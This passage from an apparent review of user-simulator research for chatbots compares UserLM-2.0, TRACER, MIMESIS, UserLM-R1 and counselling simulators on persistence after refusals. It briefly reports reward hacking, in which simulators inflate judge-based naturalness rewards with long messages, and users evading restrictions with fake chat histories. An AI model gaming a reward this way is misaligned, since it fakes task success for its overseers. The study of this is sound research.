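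Lowering the assistant's score doesn't establish that a simulator is realistic, since a user who typed nonsense would lower it too. Suh and colleagues have better evidence. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a prompted simulator was no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons with it. The copy trained with a fine-tuned simulator, built much like UserLM-8b, won 58%. So real users' messages contain something useful that a role-playing prompt misses, although the study doesn't isolate reactions to refusals.

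### Holding on to a goal but leaving parts out

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested UserLM-8b, which had appeared a year earlier, on 2,000 goals taken from real WildChat conversations. They split each goal into one to seven parts and checked how many the simulated user brought up. UserLM-8b conveyed 64.2% of the parts on average, less than any of the six prompted assistant models (77% to 86%). Its share fell from 88% for one-part goals to 47% for seven-part goals.

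The simulator also mentioned no part of the goal in 31.2% of its messages, compared with 6.9% for real users. Gul and colleagues show a conversation in which it leaves before stating all its requirements, but it also often failed to leave. Only 37.5% of its conversations contained an exit marker, so most continued until the program reached its limit.

A model can resist redirection 95% of the time and still get these results because the two tests make different demands. In the earlier test, the user has one question, already written out in the conversation, and has to repeat it once. In the later test, the user has to work through several requests over several messages and remember what is left, though nobody tries to distract them. A library patron could refuse the e-book every time and still forget to mention the date they need. The two scores are fairly close (95% and 88%) for one-part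 goals, where the tasks are most alike.

The training method probably contributes to the forgetting. The summaries in the training data are deliberately vague, so the model learns to make up the details of a request and gets little practice in following a list. Most of the training conversations were also short. In Gul and colleagues' test, the simulator has to infer the parts from a general summary, but that can't explain the whole gap because the prompted models had to do the same.

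Gul and colleagues also found that more than half of UserLM-8b's conversations failed a basic check for copying the instructions, repeating an earlier message, or writing the assistant's side of the conversation. This matters for studies of persistence because real people do resend refused requests, so a program that counts repeated messages would record some of these malfunctions as persistence. To address the forgetting, Gul and colleagues developed a successor, UserLM-2.0, which adds reinforcement learning.

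### What the training data leave out

A simulator trained by imitation can learn only what its logs contain, and less than 1% of the assistant replies in WildChat are refusals. UserLM-8b's training examples include about 704,000 assistant replies. At a 1% refusal rate, about 7,000 of these would be refusals, many of them unrelated to safety.

Filtering then removes many of the conversations in which a safety refusal is likely. According to Suh and colleagues, the public version of WildChat-1M leaves out conversations that either of two automatic tools had flagged as toxic. In the larger WildChat-4.8M, the same kind of filtering removed 1.54 million conversations and kept 3.20 million, so about a third of the collection is missing. The training sets compare as follows:

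| Simulator | Source and size of training set | Toxic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | WildChat-1M, 343,951 conversations | Almost certainly removed |
| Suh and colleagues' simulator | WildChat-1M, 268,636 | Removed |
| Starting model for UserLM-2.0 | WildChat-4.8M, 167,625 | Removed, with a further search for toxic words |
| USP-8b | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 94,874 | Kept in the source; unclear for this subset |
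| TRACER (described below) | Customer-service sessions, 8,040 | Harmful content removed |

The entry for UserLM-8b is an inference. Naous and colleagues don't describe a toxicity filter, but their 478,498 English conversations are close to the 474,405 that Suh and colleagues found in the filtered release after removing duplicates. Among the sources, only *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) keeps unsafe conversations, which it tags. The tags cover about 5% of the collection, but the true share is probably higher because the tagging tool misses some unsafe conversations.

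The refusals left after filtering are probably a skewed sample. A toxicity filter is likely to remove a conversation in which someone asks for an explicit story and argues when the assistant declines, but not one in which someone asks for a PDF the assistant can't produce. A simulator trained on the remaining conversations will mostly learn from people reacting to technical limits and to mistaken refusals of harmless requests. It may then respond to a safety refusal as if the assistant had misunderstood. None of these teams trained the same simulator with and without the toxic conversations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

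Other steps in preparing the data affect persistence in less obvious ways:

- Every conversation is a separate set of examples, so a person who retries in a new conversation teaches the model to leave after a refusal.
- Gul and colleagues dropped all conversations with only one user message, because they wanted to simulate longer exchanges. This removes everyone who left after the first reply. In the data that remain, every user who met a refusal at the start wrote back.
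- They also removed conversations in which users seemed to be getting around WildChat's restrictions by pasting a made-up chat history into the first message. This makes sense for modelling ordinary users, but some of the most determined ones go with it.

The first of these makes the simulator give up too easily and the second makes it too persistent, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

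Another difficulty is that the logs are old. Those in WildChat-1M end in May 2024. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator can become unrealistic when an assistant's replies differ from those in the simulator's training data. They suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only the next few messages. For refusals, that would mean collecting new logs from current assistants and having the simulator take over just after the assistant declines.

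### TRACER: natural messages, wrong decisions

Commercial logs avoid some of these gaps because they record the user's final decision. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used conversations between mobile app users and merchants' customer-service agents. The agent tries to get the user's contact details, and a session counts as a success for the merchant if the user provides them. As in the matchmaking study, the user is the one who may decline.

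Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each user message with a reason and a score for how interested the user seemed. The researchers fine-tuned a model to produce a reason, a score and a message at each turn, and tested it on 3,866 other sessions. In the real sessions, 51.2% of users gave their details, but the fine-tuned simulator did so in only 12.2% of its sessions.

The fine-tuned simulator's messages were nonetheless fairly convincing. When annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side, they picked out the real one 61.8% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with more than 98% when the simulator was a general-purpose assistant model. A simulator can therefore sound much like a customer and still turn down the merchant far too often. Fine-tuning caused that excess resistance here, whereas the usual complaint is that simulators are too compliant. Prompted models erred in both directions,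 with success rates between 5.8% and 79.7%.

TRACER adds reinforcement learning to correct this. The simulator plays out whole conversations and gets a higher reward if its final interest score matches the real user's and if its interest rose and fell in a similar way. The second part of the reward is

R = η · exp(−α (D + β |T* − T|) / T).

Here *T* and *T\** are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and *D* is the total difference between their interest scores after aligning the two sequences so that one can move faster than the other. The constants α and β set how severe the penalties are, and η lowers the reward if interest hardly changes. For example, if a real user's scores are 1, 1, 2, 3 and the simulated user's are 1, 2, 3, the alignment matches the first simulated score to both of the real 1s, so *D* is zero and only the difference in length lowers the reward.

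After this training, 50.5% of simulated users gave their details. That rate doesn't show whether the right individuals agreed, but the simulator also matched the real user's decision in 79.2% of sessions, up from 57.6% with fine-tuning alone. Annotators could no longer tell its conversations from real ones (49.5% correct). The reward for matching the course of the conversation contributed only a little, since the simulator still matched 77.4% of decisions without it.

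Some of the agreement may come from how the researchers built the data. The labelling model read each whole conversation before scoring it, so early scores may reflect how the session ended. The test set also has roughly equal numbers of users who gave their details and users who didn't, so the 51.2% figure reflects the sample's makeup rather than a natural rate. Because Chen and colleagues filtered out inappropriate content, the angriest customers may be missing. TRACER is good evidence that imitating messages one at a time doesn't guarantee realistic decisions, but it shows little about how people respond when an assistant refuses them.

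### The case for base models

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that developers could skip fine-tuning and use a base model directly. A base model has learned from text by a huge number of people. If *c* is the conversation so far, *u* the next message, and *z* the kind of person writing and their state of mind, the distribution the model approximates is

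p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The model's prediction of the next message is a mixture of what different people would write, weighted by how likely each is to be the writer given the conversation. Assistant training replaces this mixture with a single consistent voice.

A mixture is an attractive way to represent persistence because an ideal model would infer how persistent a user is from the conversation alone, without a persona or a budget. In the introduction's invented population, half of users try again with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.95, so the model would continue after 57.5% of first refusals. A user who has already tried again once has an 83% chance (0.95 / 1.15) of being in the more persistent half, so the model would continue after 82% of second refusals.

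Kang and colleagues tested this idea on real conversations by having base models and their assistant versions write the user's next message. On a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, where 1 means indistinguishable, base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS conversations, and the assistant versions scored substantially lower. In a travel-planning task, assistant models playing the user stated three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did. A simulated user that gives every reason in its first message can only repeat itself or give in after a refusal.

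Naous and colleagues, however, found that base models without fine-tuning predicted users' messages worse than the assistant versions did (a perplexity of 48.1 against 21.4 for the larger Llama model on WildChat). One likely reason is that their tests included opening messages, which the model had to predict from only a summary, whereas Kang and colleagues always supplied some real conversation first. A base model may need examples of a person's writing before it can imitate them, which would be a problem for tests that supply no earlier messages.

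Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models also tend to lose track of what the user wanted in long conversations. They propose a *tandem model*, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model chooses one without editing it. The chosen messages kept nearly all of the base model's resemblance to human text. However, the simulated user could again give up too easily after a refusal if the assistant model tends to choose candidates that politely accept it. The experiments don't rule this out, because they score single messages within real conversations and never test whether a simulated user persists through several refusals.

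## Reinforcement learning for simulators that stay on their goal

Fine-tuning trains a simulator one message at a time, so it doesn't directly penalise a simulated user for leaving before making all its requests. Reinforcement learning can, because it scores whole conversations. But most published systems reward the simulated user for making all its requests, which is different from trying again after the assistant declines.

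### From a score to a change in behaviour

The usual method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. For a user simulator, one training step works like this:

1. The simulator gets a hidden goal and holds several separate conversations about it with an assistant. The conversations differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
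2. Each finished conversation gets a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the conversation's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that user messages from conversations with a positive advantage become more likely, and those from conversations with a negative advantage less likely.
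5. A cap limits how far one step can change the probability of any token. Many systems also add a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

For UserLM-2.0, the successor to UserLM-8b, Gul and colleagues used 64 goals per step and eight conversations per goal, for 156 steps.

GRPO can only favour behaviour that appears in at least one of the attempts. If a simulator accepts the first refusal in all eight conversations, a reward for persistence will not teach it to persist. This is a good reason to start from a model trained on messages from real users, some of whom do try again.

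Developers also train models to break an assistant's safeguards, but they reward those models for success, not for resembling people.

### The reward for UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on real users' messages and then trained it further with this reward:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

- **Quality** is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats one of its own messages word for word, or starts writing the assistant's side. Otherwise it is 1.
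- **Coverage** is the share of the goal's parts that the user brings up, as counted by a judge model.
- **Naturalness** is 1 if a discriminator puts the chance that the user is real above 50%, and 0 if not.
- **Termination** is +0.2 if the user leaves after bringing up every part, −0.2 if it leaves earlier, and 0 if it is still there after six messages.

The simulator gets a summary of the goal, while the coverage judge gets a numbered list of things to ask. The summary might mention only a library loan and a planned visit. A simulator that had the list could earn full coverage by paraphrasing it in its first message. With only the summary, it has to work out what someone with that goal would ask. To keep this fair, the researchers had a language model rewrite the list items so that a reader could guess them from the summary.

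As an invented example, suppose the judge's list for the library patron has four parts: renew a loan, ask about late fees, reserve another book, and ask about opening hours. The chatbot refuses the renewal and helps with everything else. Here are four attempts, with one request per message, all of which the discriminator takes for real:

| What the patron does | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward | Advantage |
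|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the refusal, asks the other three things, leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 2.2 | +0.96 |
| Argues twice about the renewal, asks the other three things, runs out of messages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | +0.73 |
| Argues once, asks about late fees, leaves annoyed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.09 |
| Resends the renewal request word for word, asks the other three things, leaves | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 | −1.60 |

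The patron gets the highest reward by dropping the renewal request at once. Arguing adds no reward, and in this example it lowers the total by 0.2 because it uses up the message in which the patron would have left. Walking out over the refusal lowers the total by more than arguing does.

Resending a refused request scores zero, even though real users do it. The rule exists because fine-tuned simulators get stuck repeating themselves, but it also penalizes a simulator that repeats a request the way a stubborn user would.

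No part of this reward depends on the assistant's replies, because the quality judge, the coverage judge and the discriminator all receive only the user's messages and some version of the goal. Gul and colleagues left the assistant's messages out of the discriminator's input because it could otherwise identify every simulated conversation from the assistant's style alone. Leaving them out also means that a user who argues after a refusal and one who argues after getting exactly what they asked for can earn the same reward. The reward therefore trains UserLM-2.0 to stay on task, and persistence after a refusal affects the reward only incidentally.

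### Why the discriminator has to keep changing

The discriminator is a small model (395 million parameters) trained on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Gul and colleagues retrain it every 25 steps. Half of the new training data comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so that the simulator can't go back to fooling the discriminator in ways that worked before.

An invented case shows what retraining does. Suppose 40% of real users try again after a refusal but only 10% of simulated users do, and suppose the discriminator can recognise a retry. In an equal mix of real and simulated conversations, one with a retry is real with probability

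0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%,

and one without a retry is real with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

With the threshold at 50%, retrying earns the naturalness reward and giving up doesn't, so the simulator starts to retry more often. If the discriminator keeps learning, this incentive disappears once 40% of simulated users retry, because a retry then no longer helps distinguish simulated users from real ones. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding retries until every simulated user retried every time. So in principle, retraining the discriminator can teach a simulator how often people persist, while a fixed reward can only push it in one direction.

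UserLM-2.0's discriminator can't do exactly this because it never receives the refusal. It can detect that a user has repeated a request, but not why the user did so.

The experiments bear out the difference between a frozen and a changing discriminator, though for style and length, not retries. Against a frozen one, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues also tried two rewards from a judge model, one in which it rated naturalness from 1 to 5 and one in which it chose between a real and a simulated conversation:

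| Source of the naturalness reward | Passed as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Judge model choosing the real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Judge model rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Discriminator trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |

All three alternatives did worse on naturalness than having no naturalness reward. This is a clear case of reward hacking. The simulators trained with a judge model wrote up to 400 words per message. The judge wasn't very good to begin with, as it picked out the real conversation only 71% of the time in a test of its prompt.

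The simulated user needs a separate reward for ending conversations. Removing the termination bonus of 0.2 cut the share of conversations that the simulated user ended from 82.8% to 32.6%, although coverage stayed high. The large effect of such a small bonus is encouraging for anyone who wants realistic abandonment. A developer could presumably tie a similar bonus to when real users leave after a refusal, but nobody seems to have tried it with this system.

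### How close UserLM-2.0 comes to real users

Gul and colleagues ran every simulator on the same goals as UserLM-8b, with four conversations per goal. They call a conversation *valid* if it passes the quality check, the user ends it, the user brings up at least 80% of the goal, and at least one of three discriminators judges it more likely real than not. One discriminator is Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

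| Simulator | Coverage | User ended it | Passed as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 49.8% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 37.5% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' simulator | 60.7% | 66.4% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 62.5% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.2% |

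UserLM-2.0 produces valid conversations more than three times as often as the best simulator released before it. About two fifths of that gain came from a better fine-tuned starting model, before reinforcement learning began. Real users score 80.2% because some of their conversations fail the automatic checks, so a perfect simulator wouldn't reach 100% either. Validity still drops from 91% for goals with one part to 13% for goals with seven, although every earlier simulator scores below 1% on seven-part goals.

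The naturalness measure is lenient, because fooling one of three discriminators is enough. The strictest discriminator, trained specifically to recognise the simulator under test, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning and far below the 96.4% for real users. A second, trained on all the simulators together, also gave lower scores after reinforcement learning (36.1%, down from 50.7%). Only the score from Pangram, the third discriminator, rose, from 50.7% to 59.2%. Reinforcement learning clearly made the simulator better at its task, but the evidence that it stayed as natural depends heavily on which discriminator one trusts.

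Gul and colleagues came fairly close to measuring persistence by counting messages in which the user only repeats parts of the goal they had already mentioned. These made up 33.3% of real users' messages, 33.0% of UserLM-2.0's, and 36% to 57% of those from prompted assistant models. UserLM-2.0 repeats itself about as often as real users do, but the fine-tuned model it started from was already close, at 31.8%. The count is evidence about the level gap but not the stance gap, because it ignores how the assistant replied.

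### MIMESIS: difficult behaviour on cue

Only one of these systems explicitly rewards persistence after a refusal. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages. The models first learned from 21.2 million examples to predict the user's next message, then learned to write a private thought before each message, and finally went through reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once.

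The private thoughts come from ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The assistant sees only the messages. Reports like these could explain why people give up after a refusal, which chat logs don't show.

Adding the thoughts also reversed a drop in reasoning length and benchmark performance. On a task called Mistakes, the original 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before answering and scored 60.7. Fine-tuning on messages alone cut the median to 56 words and the score to 25.7, presumably because people's logged messages contain no reasoning to imitate. MIMESIS, with ThoughtTrace, wrote a median of 583 words and scored 63.0.

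To find out how real users are difficult, the researchers had GPT-5.6 label ThoughtTrace conversations and merge the labels into 13 behaviours. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated (41% of the instances). Shifting goalposts came next at 13%, followed by refusing to clarify at 11%. These six are the closest to persistence, or to its opposite:

| Behaviour in MIMESIS | What the user does | Closest term |
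|---|---|---|
| Infeasibility persistence | Keeps asking for something after learning that it is unavailable or against policy | Persistence |
| Impatient low-signal pressure | Shows urgency or displeasure without saying what to fix | Pushback |
| Belittling or entitled pressure | Uses insults or entitled language to press the assistant | Pushback, possibly escalation |
| Incremental goalpost shifting | Adds or tightens demands once the assistant has made progress | Neither: the goal itself changes |
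| Clarification noncooperation | Declines to answer the assistant's question, or answers only part of it | Neither: the user is the one refusing |
| Unresolved thread abandonment | Drops a topic before reaching the goal | Abandonment |

The simulator practises these behaviours in customer-service scenarios with written policies. Each scenario assigns it one behaviour, or none in a third of cases, and gives it up to eight messages. GPT-5.5 then scores whether the behaviour appears (*e*), whether it comes at a fitting moment (*p*), whether the user sounds natural (*n*), and whether the user stays consistent with the facts of the case (*c*):

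reward = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

The program halves the reward if the simulated user describes its behaviour instead of acting it out. At the start of training, 41% of the larger model's conversations included lines in which the user announced that it was about to play a frustrated customer. This had largely stopped within 50 steps.

The timing term rewards well-timed persistence, but badly timed insistence still earns much more than giving in. Suppose the library patron has to show infeasibility persistence. If the patron keeps asking after the chatbot has explained the reservation, the scores might be *e* = 1, *p* = 1, *n* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, for a reward of 0.96. If the patron starts insisting before the chatbot has refused anything, *p* might drop to 0.2 and the reward to 0.72. A patron who pleasantly takes the e-book would get *e* = 0 and *p* = 0, and would earn only 0.30 even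 with full marks for *n* and *c*.

That is reasonable when the scenario calls for insistence. But it means the reward teaches the simulator to persist when instructed, and whoever writes the scenarios decides what share of users persist. Phan and colleagues say the frequencies in their sample aren't estimates of how common each behaviour is, and they don't use those frequencies to decide how often each behaviour appears in training.

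On scenarios held back from training, the larger model's average behaviour reward rose from 0.647 to 0.875, with the biggest gains in showing the behaviour and in timing it. The models scored 0.98 to 0.99 for cooperation when the scenario assigned no difficult behaviour, so the training didn't make them difficult in general.

### How faithful MIMESIS is

Four benchmarks compare the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS with other simulators:

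| Benchmark | What it measures | MIMESIS | Best other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealUserSim | Match with real users' style, information sharing and pacing | 94.0 | 80.6 (Claude Opus 5) |
| SOUL-Index | Performance on 23 simulation tasks | 65.7 | 64.9 (Claude Opus 5) |
| τ-USI | Match with people's behaviour and results in customer-service tasks | 80.2 | 80.4 (Osim-8B, also a trained simulator) |
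| SimulatorArena | How far a judge's accuracy at spotting the simulated user is from chance, in points (lower is better) | 38.7 | 42.3 (Claude Opus 5) |

The behaviour training accounts for part of this. Without it, the same model scored 73.9 on τ-USI, 92.3 on RealUserSim and 41.0 on SimulatorArena. But the judge in SimulatorArena still distinguishes MIMESIS from people most of the time.

τ-USI includes a score for how users react when the agent makes a mistake or fails to do what they asked, which is as near as these benchmarks get to a refusal. MIMESIS scores 92.5 out of 100 there, against 82.8 for GPT-5.5 and 60.5 for Claude Opus 5, and agreement between human annotators is only slightly higher at 93.5. This is a strong result, although the score compares averages, such as how often users express dissatisfaction overall, and so can't reveal a stance gap.

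In one conversation, where it played an English learner, MIMESIS avoided the error that Huang found in GPT-6 Luna. The assistant claimed to have added commas that weren't in its corrected sentences. The real learner thanked it and moved on, and MIMESIS also accepted the explanation. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the same learner, pointed out the inconsistency.

A second example shows the opposite. The instructions describe a private person who is reluctant to share information unless absolutely necessary and wants to swap a desk lamp for a cheaper one. The human participant asked once why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both in the next message. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details without hesitating. The smaller MIMESIS model hesitated and then cooperated, much as the person did. The larger MIMESIS model kept refusing to identify itself and, by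 its seventh message, was asking for a transfer to someone else. It treated a mild preference as a fixed rule, even though it scores better than the smaller one on most of the benchmarks.

### UserLM-R1: users who bargain

Simulated users can also give in too easily when the agent is the one who wants something. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulators for calls that a business agent starts, such as sales calls. They criticize earlier simulators for accepting the agent's terms after one negative reply.

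Before each message, UserLM-R1 reasons privately about the agent's goal, which of the user's concerns are at stake, and what to do next. It also updates four states: trust, emotion, patience and participation. The patience state resembles a refusal budget, except that the language model determines when patience decreases.

After fine-tuning on generated examples of this reasoning, the researchers applied GRPO. Part of the reward depends on the format. The rest comes from a rubric that covers fidelity to the character, the quality of the reasoning, whether the message follows from it, and *strategic capability*, which is the simulated user's ability to recognise a trap and take the initiative from the agent.

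The test for this has 220 dialogues with 11 kinds of trap, including false deadlines, hidden fees and compulsory extras. In one dialogue, a repair shop quotes 400 yuan for a phone screen and presents the labour fee, adhesive and screen protector as mandatory. Three of the five models simply agreed. UserLM-R1 asked which part of the 400 yuan was necessary.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 74.5 for strategy on the trap dialogues, compared with 59.1 for the best competitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On ordinary calls, the 32-billion-parameter model made more progress towards the user's goal than DeepSeek-R1 (57.5 against 46.9), though their overall scores were almost identical. Three human evaluators preferred it to both competitors on the trap dialogues. On ordinary calls, they preferred it to Gemini but slightly favoured DeepSeek-R1, which won 48 comparisons and lost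 44. In the smaller version, reinforcement learning raised goal progress from 39.4 to 46.0 and strategy from 56.9 to 60.0, so fine-tuning and the reasoning steps accounted for much of the performance.

A user who resists traps may not be realistic. Zhang and colleagues based the traps on real fraud, which exists because it works on people. They also matched the traps to the user profiles, so that a user likely to fear missing out would face a false deadline, for example. The scoring then rewards that user for seeing through the trap. In a dialogue about an offer cut from 999 to 99 yuan, DeepSeek-R1, playing the user, identified the obvious sales pitch in its private reasoning but bought anyway because 99 yuan was so little to lose. The researchers count this as a failure, though plenty of shoppers would do the same.

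This reward concerns keeping a goal under pressure, and it would discourage the library patron from taking the e-book just because the chatbot recommended it, but it has no term for asking again after a refusal. An assistant that declines a request isn't manipulating the user, yet a simulator trained to look for manipulation might treat an honest explanation as a trick, a possibility the experiments don't test.

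### Rewards for keeping to a persona

Other systems reward a simulated user for remaining the same person throughout a conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) had language models score a simulated person's consistency and used the scores as rewards. According to *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper found that penalising drift from the persona worked better than prompting.

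MUSE simulates Chinese-speaking users in six areas, including medical, legal and customer-service conversations. To build a profile of each real user, one model repeatedly plays the user from a draft profile, and a second model compares each result with the real conversation and revises the profile. These revisions could help with persistence, because a first draft may omit that a person asked three times before giving up.

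Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on expert scores of example messages. The experts gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for human likeness, consistency with the persona, and coherence with the conversation so far. The reward was the model's average rating over all the user's messages. The researchers saved the hardest 10% of conversations for reinforcement learning, ranking difficulty by how many constraints the user had, how much information the user held back, and how often the user changed their mind.

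If the reward is averaged over messages, a simulated user that wrongly drops its goal in one message out of ten can still receive a reward of 0.9, even though that one message may decide whether the assistant passes a test.

Consistency is also an uncertain guide to persistence. The reward favours stubbornness if the profile describes a stubborn person, but it provides little guidance on whether the user should try again if the profile doesn't mention this trait. A judge might even mistake a realistic change for drift. For example, the polite library patron from the introduction ends up threatening to write to the director, but this is the same person reacting to the chatbot.

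### Turing rewards

The reward in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* is better placed to capture reactions, because its judge receives the conversation so far along with the real and simulated replies. It gives the pair a score *s* from 1 (the human message is clearly the real one) to 7 (the simulated message looks like the real one). The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A simulated message that the judge can't tell from the real one gets *s* = 4 and a reward of 0.5. The reward stops rising at *s* = 5, where it is 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator could keep raising its reward by seeming more human than an actual human, a form of reward hacking that appeared in early experiments.

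They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chats with assistants and on Reddit discussions. In a test with 360 people, participants read some of a person's earlier messages and then chose which of two replies that person had written. A simulator can do no better than 50% if its replies are just as convincing as the real ones, unless people find them more convincing:

| Training | Chats: simulated reply chosen | Reddit: simulated reply chosen |
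|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward did significantly better than fine-tuning and the similarity reward on chats, but on Reddit it beat only fine-tuning. In most conditions, people were worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at spotting the simulated reply, so a result near 50% partly reflects how hard the task is.

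This seems to contradict Gul and colleagues' finding that a judge model made simulators less natural, but the set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The Turing judge has 397 billion parameters, while theirs had 9 billion, and it assesses a single reply and is given the person's earlier messages. Training also penalised replies much longer or shorter than the real one, which would have stopped the growth in length that spoiled Gul and colleagues' versions. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

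This design is attractive for refusals because the judge sees both the refusal and the real person's reaction. If the real patron replied "Check again" and the simulated patron wrote "Great, thank you", the judge could compare the two. But the reward has no term for goals or persistence, and it applies to one reply at a time, after a real history. The simulator never has to continue a conversation containing its own earlier messages through a second and third refusal.

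It also doesn't fix how often users should persist. Suppose again that 40% of real users retry after a certain refusal. A reward of 1 for doing what the real person did, and 0 otherwise, would teach the simulator never to retry. That matches the person 60% of the time, whereas retrying at the human rate of 40% matches only

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%

of the time. The Turing judge avoids this trap to some extent, since it can accept any reply that the person might plausibly have written. But if it finds a retry and an exit equally plausible, both earn the same reward, and the simulator could settle on either one. Teaching the rate takes a reward that compares many simulated reactions with many real ones, as a retrained discriminator does, and that discriminator would have to receive the refusals too.

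## Simulated therapy clients trained to resist

Most of the reinforcement learning systems described so far use a judge model or a discriminator to decide whether a user's reaction is realistic. Counselling research offers an alternative, since it has a theory of why people turn down help and practitioners who have often seen it happen. Two simulators from 2026, ResistClient (trained) and CARS (prompted), build on that theory.

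### What counsellors call resistance

*Addressing Client Resistance* (Watson, 2006) defines *resistance* clinically as avoiding or reducing the self-disclosure an interviewer asks for, because disclosing would cause discomfort or anxiety. So the client refuses and the counsellor keeps trying, much as when a chatbot user turns down a redirection. Resistance overlaps with persistence when clients hold on to their own topic or plan, but a client can also resist by saying very little, with no goal beyond being left alone.

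Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, use five types of resistance for ResistClient:

| Type | What the client does | Presumed motive | What tends to set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Interrupts, rejects the counsellor's direction, clings to their own view | Staying in control | Direct advice, or attempts to reframe the problem |
| Emotional | Shows anger, sadness or despair | Not facing a deeper pain | Questions that stir up strong feelings too soon |
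| Defensive | Questions the counsellor's competence or methods, is sarcastic | Keeping inner conflicts at bay | Threats to the client's self-image |
| Avoidant | Changes the subject, evades questions, gives irrelevant detail | Keeping core conflicts out of the conversation | Questions about those conflicts |
| Compliant | Agrees vaguely without engaging | Avoiding the issue without a confrontation | Invitations to go deeper |

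Controlling resistance is the type closest to how a persistent chatbot user behaves. Compliant resistance is the hardest to measure, because a client who says "okay, I'll think about it" and then carries on as before hasn't objected, so a program that counts pushback would record the redirection as a success.

These five types aren't a standard list, and Watson describes four broader categories from a 1989 paper by Akira Otani. They cover how much clients say, what they talk about, how they say it, and whether they keep to arrangements such as attending and paying. Watson also points out that counsellors can cause resistance by choosing an unsuitable technique, and that some see resistance whenever a client doesn't respond as they expected. A simulated client who resists regardless of what the counsellor does would therefore be a poor model of the theory.

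### Writing resistance into recorded sessions

Open collections of counselling sessions contain little resistance, according to Liu and colleagues, because privacy and ethical rules tend to filter out difficult exchanges. They therefore took 1,849 sessions from ProPsyC, a collection of real Chinese counselling conversations, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 add resistance to them:

1. The model summarises the client in a profile covering the current problem, long-standing vulnerabilities, recent triggers, whatever keeps the problem going, and the client's strengths.
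2. It checks each of the counsellor's turns for something that would plausibly provoke this particular client.
3. When it finds such a turn, it rewrites the client's reply to show one of the five types of resistance.
4. It adjusts at most three further turns so that the conversation still makes sense.
5. It labels every client turn with a reaction type (the five above or one of two cooperative types) and a short explanation of the motive.

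Each session gets at most one main episode of resistance. The process produced 1,761 sessions with resistance, or 95% of the total.

These limits keep much of the original conversation and tie the resistance to something the counsellor said. But they also mean the data contain few, if any, clients who resist renewed attempts throughout a session, which is the pattern most relevant to persistence.

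Four licensed counsellors checked the model's labels on 100 conversations. Their agreement with the model was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mainly because the model often labelled ordinary cooperation as compliant resistance. The researchers tightened the definition so that a client's agreeing counts as resistance only if it obstructs what the counsellor is trying to explore, and the score rose to 0.72.

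Compliant resistance is still the most common type in the finished data, with 1,277 of 3,355 labels, followed by defensive (975), emotional (624), avoidant (363) and controlling (116). Liu and colleagues take this order as evidence that the data is realistic, since open confrontation is rare in Chinese counselling. But DeepSeek chose the reactions, so the order is evidence of how the model portrays clients rather than how real clients behave.

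### Rewarding the motive as well as the reply

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the rewritten sessions. The model learned to take the client's profile and the conversation so far and produce a reaction type, a reply and a reason.

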